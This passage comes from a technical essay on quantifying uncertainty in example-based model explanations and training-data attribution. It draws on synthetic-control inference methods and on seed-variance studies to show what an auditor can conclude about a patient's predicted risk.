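None of this affects SimplEx's reconstruction of Joe's score, which involves no random error, but it does affect a doctor who estimates Joe's risk from what happened to the patients. If Bill and Max each had a 70% risk of death, the weighted share who died would have a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. With five equally weighted patients it would still be 20 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take an effective number of 84 patients. The short lists that make SimplEx readable are therefore far too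 short for estimating a risk by counting deaths.

### Averaged cases look too certain

Averaging past cases gives a steadier estimate of what to expect for Joe, but his own outcome will still include as much chance as any other person's. The gap between a real case and a perfectly matched average has a variance of σ²(1 + Σ*w*²), which for West Germany means a standard deviation 13% larger than a single country's.

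Curth and colleagues point out that this is a problem when researchers build a whole comparison group from averaged patients. In their example, a patient's expected survival, in units we can read as years, is 3 plus the value of a single characteristic. Actual survival differs from this by a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The target patients have a value of 2 and the available cases have values of 1.5 and 3, so weights of two thirds and one third match the target exactly. The percentages below follow from this set-up if the errors are normally distributed.

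| Group | Average survival | Die within 2 years | Live beyond 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients like the target | 5.0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Averages of two cases | 5.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Nearest single case | 4.5 | 10.6% | 4.0% |

The averaged group has the right mean but too few early deaths and too few long survivors. If a trial compared patients on an ineffective new drug with this group, the drug would seem to triple the number of early deaths.

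The problem gets worse as more cases share the weight. When several sets of weights fit equally well, the set the software finds depends on where its search starts. On the Rotterdam breast cancer data, starting from random weights instead of the nearest patient spread the weight over many more patients and gave predicted survival times much too close to the mean. SimplEx starts from equal weights, so it may have the same tendency, though this is an inference.

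Curth and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of Σ*w*² from the squared residual when fitting, which favors concentrated weights. With a small multiple, the averaged patients' survival curves became more realistic, though less so than those from single matches. Their individual predictions were still better than those from single matches, but worse than those from averaging without the added term.

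Averages that share a case are also not independent. Suppose Bill has 66% of the weight in one explanation and splits the weight equally with one other patient in a second. If the two explanations have no other patient in common, the noise in their averages has a correlation of about 0.63. A doctor who reads ten explanations that all rely on Bill therefore learns much less than from ten separate comparisons.

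### Conformal inference

The variance formula treats the weights as given, but economists estimate them from noisy data. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, allow for this by asking which effects would make the year after an event look like an ordinary year. For West Germany in 1995, the procedure would be:

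1. Propose an effect, such as a loss of 1,500 dollars per head.
2. Add 1,500 dollars to the real GDP figure for 1995. If the proposal is right, this gives GDP without reunification.
3. Fit the weights on all the years before reunification and on the adjusted 1995.
4. Compute the gap between West Germany and its synthetic version in each of these years.
5. Take as the p-value the share of years, counting 1995 itself, whose gap is at least as large as the gap in 1995.
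6. Repeat this for many proposed effects and keep those with a p-value above 0.1. They form a 90% confidence interval.

With thirty earlier years, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or 0.032, compared with 0.059 for the placebo test across seventeen countries. To test several later years at once, the analyst shifts the whole series of gaps in a circle, which keeps neighbouring years together.

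The fitting includes 1995, the year being tested, because fitting makes the gaps small in the years it uses. If 1995 were left out, its gap would tend to stand out even if nothing had happened. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated both versions with 50 donors and a test that should wrongly reject a true proposal 10% of the time. The rejection rate was closer to 10% when the fitting included the tested year and used only 19 earlier years than when it left that year out and used 99.

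The interval contains the true effect at least 90% of the time if the gaps are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely once we remove the true effect. This holds even if the weights are badly wrong, although bad weights produce large gaps, which widen the interval. Exchangeability often fails in economic data because they have trends and cycles. The method is then still approximately valid if the estimated weights predict accurately and the shocks both keep the same distribution over time and depend only weakly on shocks long past.

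Neither version requires the event to be randomly assigned. But both would fail if the event changed the shocks themselves, for example by making the West German economy more volatile. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend always checking the assumptions by running the same test on a backdated event.

### Prediction intervals

Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2019), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, split the error in the estimated effect into two parts. One comes from the difference between the estimated weights and the best weights, meaning those that would minimise the expected squared error before the event. The other is the shock that would separate the country from its synthetic version even with the best weights. They bound the error from the weights by simulation:

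1. Fit the weights and use the remaining gaps before the event to estimate how much chance could have disturbed the fit.
2. Draw many random disturbances of that size.
3. For each one, find the highest and lowest outcomes that any weights compatible with it would predict.
4. Take a range wide enough to cover these extremes 95% of the time.

They then add a 95% range for the shock. Each range fails at most 5% of the time, so both hold at once at least 90% of the time.

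Suppose the estimated effect is a loss of $1,500, and the estimate could be off in either direction by up to $300 because of the weights and up to $600 because of the shock. The interval then runs from a loss of $600 to a loss of $2,400.

The range for the shock is the weaker part, because nobody has observed the shock. Cattaneo and colleagues offer three ways to estimate this range from the gaps before the event. The first is to assume that extreme shocks are no more common than under a normal distribution, which gives a cautious range of 2.7 standard deviations on either side. The second is to assume that the distribution of shocks has the same shape as that of the past gaps, apart from its centre and scale, which usually gives a narrower range. The third is to use quantile regression to estimate the limits directly from the donors' outcomes.

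All three methods need strong assumptions about how the past resembles the future, so Cattaneo and colleagues treat them as starting points and ask how large the shock would have to be to explain the whole effect. In the example with a loss of 1,500 dollars, the shock would have to be 1,200 dollars, twice the assumed limit.

For California's tobacco programme, actual cigarette sales were generally below the intervals predicted for sales without the programme. In an analysis of yearly sales growth, only 1989 was clearly outside the intervals. The conclusion that the programme reduced sales in 1989 also held under the assumption of considerably larger shocks.

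These intervals have a more specific guarantee than conformal ones. They should cover the effect at least 90% of the time for the donor outcomes that actually occurred, not just on average over all the outcomes that might have occurred. The guarantee can fail, but failure becomes less likely as the number of years before the event grows. In simulations with 100 earlier periods and ten donors, the intervals covered well and were sometimes wider than necessary, while conformal intervals generally fell short of 90%. That shortfall may be partly because conformal intervals do not guarantee coverage for fixed donor outcomes.

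Ferguson and Ross avoid probability because they doubt that any model of random sampling suits a few hand-picked countries or states. They assume that the method's weights are no more wrong for California than for some donor, such as Virginia, where the right answer is known. In the simplest version, the result is the estimated effect plus or minus the method's error for Virginia, scaled up. A reader can then count the donors whose errors would be large enough to make an effect of zero plausible.

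### Which assumptions can an explanation meet?

None of these papers discusses explanations of models, so what follows is an inference from their assumptions.

The model's own score is known, so it needs no interval. SimplEx also doesn't estimate its weights from a series of noisy outcomes, so it lacks the repeated observations required for the simulation by Cattaneo and colleagues.

Conformal inference transfers better, as long as the aim is to predict what will happen to Joe. An auditor can draw patients at random from one population, which makes them exchangeable, whereas neighbouring years resemble each other. SimplEx also sets the weights without using recorded outcomes, so the auditor doesn't need to propose an outcome for Joe and refit. The auditor could take 99 patients with known survival times who are in neither the training data nor the corpus, predict each one's survival time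 from a weighted average of corpus patients, and sort the errors by size. Joe's prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error is then a 90% interval.

Poor weights would widen this interval, because they make the errors large. The interval would also avoid the false certainty of averaged cases, because it compares averages with real patients. But its 90% coverage applies across all patients, and coverage could be much lower for people with Joe's particular condition. The 90% figure would not hold if Joe came to the auditor's attention because his case was unusual, or if treatment has changed since the 99 patients were ill. Using only patients with known survival times can also leave out those who are still alive, which would bias the interval towards short survival.

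### What changes when the model is trained again?

A network starts from random parameters and sees its training data in a random order. Both usually depend on a number called the seed, and a different seed gives a different model. This matters most for influence, because the effect of removing one patient may be smaller than the effect of changing the seed.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this on two very small training sets, one of 150 handwritten digits and one of 500 photographs. They trained networks with and without each image, using ten seeds and five late versions of the network from each run. They then tested whether the effect of removing an image stood out from the variation among these networks. A low p-value means the effect stood out.

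With random starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. When only the order of the data varied, it was 0.025 and 0.49, so the starting parameters were the larger source of noise. Larger models had higher p-values. A vision transformer averaged 0.79 on the digits when only the order varied. Few pairs of training and test images had a stable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for those pairs.

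They also found that scores can be stable without being right. One gradient-based method had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, compared with 0.33 for the real effects of removal. An auditor who saw only that method's scores would have thought the effects were well established.

More recent work separates the noise from the signal. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained three models on many random subsets of their data, with several seeds for each subset. They divided the variance in a model's output between seeds by the variance between subsets. If this ratio is λ, and a researcher averages *R* runs for each subset, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs shrinks to

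$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where ρ is the correlation without training noise. The last three columns of the table follow from their ratios and this formula.

| Model and task | Ratio λ | Share of one run's variance due to the seed | Best possible correlation, one run | Best possible correlation, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs | 3.43 | 77% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
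| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 28% | 0.85 | 0.96 |

For the photographs, even a perfect attribution method would look mediocre if researchers checked it against only one run per subset. The language models were much less noisy, a more encouraging result than those from 2023. But leaving out a random subset removes many cases at once, and the effect of a single case is much smaller relative to the same noise.

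Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by estimating the variance between runs, which takes only two seeds per subset, and subtracting it. If a method scored 0.30 with two runs per subset and λ was 3.43, its corrected score would be about 0.49. For the photographs, the correction with two seeds left much less bias than averaging twenty seeds without it.

Averages over seeds can also hide an effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how a training case changes the range of outputs that retraining could produce. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 50% in every run when Bill is in the training data, but without him it is 20% in half of the runs and 80% in the other half. Removing Bill leaves the average at 50%, but his record kept the prediction stable. In a small regression experiment, removing one case shifted the average modestly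 but sharply increased the spread. They also identified handwritten digits predicted to have a large effect on the spread and little on the average, and retraining confirmed these predictions.

Whether variation between seeds matters to an auditor depends on the question. Joe's prediction came from the one model the hospital uses. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed for this reason, but note that averaging such results over many seeds gives the usual average effect. Fixing the seed is the right choice for finding out whether a clinic's faulty records changed Joe's prediction, provided that the developer recorded the seed. The auditor needs several seeds to find out whether such records tend to cause such predictions.

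*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models that learn from artificial tables, compares how well rankings of training cases hold up across seeds and saved versions of a model. Influence functions had a stability score of 0.85 and TRAK 0.78. Similarity of representations, the closest of the three to SimplEx, was the least stable at 0.70. Grouping the cases by the process that generated them raised the scores slightly, to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.72. An auditor might likewise get steadier answers about clinics than about individual patients, though the gain would probably be small.

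### What an auditor can measure without retraining

An auditor who can run the model but not retrain it can still calculate the effective number of cases and measure prediction errors on patients with known outcomes. Testing how sensitive the weights are also takes little computation. If a laboratory's blood test is accurate to within 5%, the auditor can vary Joe's result by that much, rerun SimplEx, and see whether Bill stays on the list. The auditor can also redraw the corpus at random from the same population to see how much the list depends on which patients are in the corpus. These checks are inferred from how SimplEx works, and no study has tested them as a set.

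Variation between training runs is harder to measure. If the developer saved several late versions of the model, the auditor can explain Joe with each of them. But these versions all share the same starting parameters, which were the larger source of noise in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. Agreement among the versions is therefore weak evidence that a new run would agree too.

A second model trained with a different seed would be much more useful, and a developer could supply one without giving up any data. The auditor could run both models on a thousand patients and compare their raw scores. If the scores typically differ by 0.6, each model's score has a standard deviation of about 0.6/√2, or 0.42, from the seed alone. With that much variation, even if a claim that one training record moved Joe's score by 0.01 were exactly right for the hospital's own model, the auditor could not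 infer from it what usually happens when a model trains without that record.
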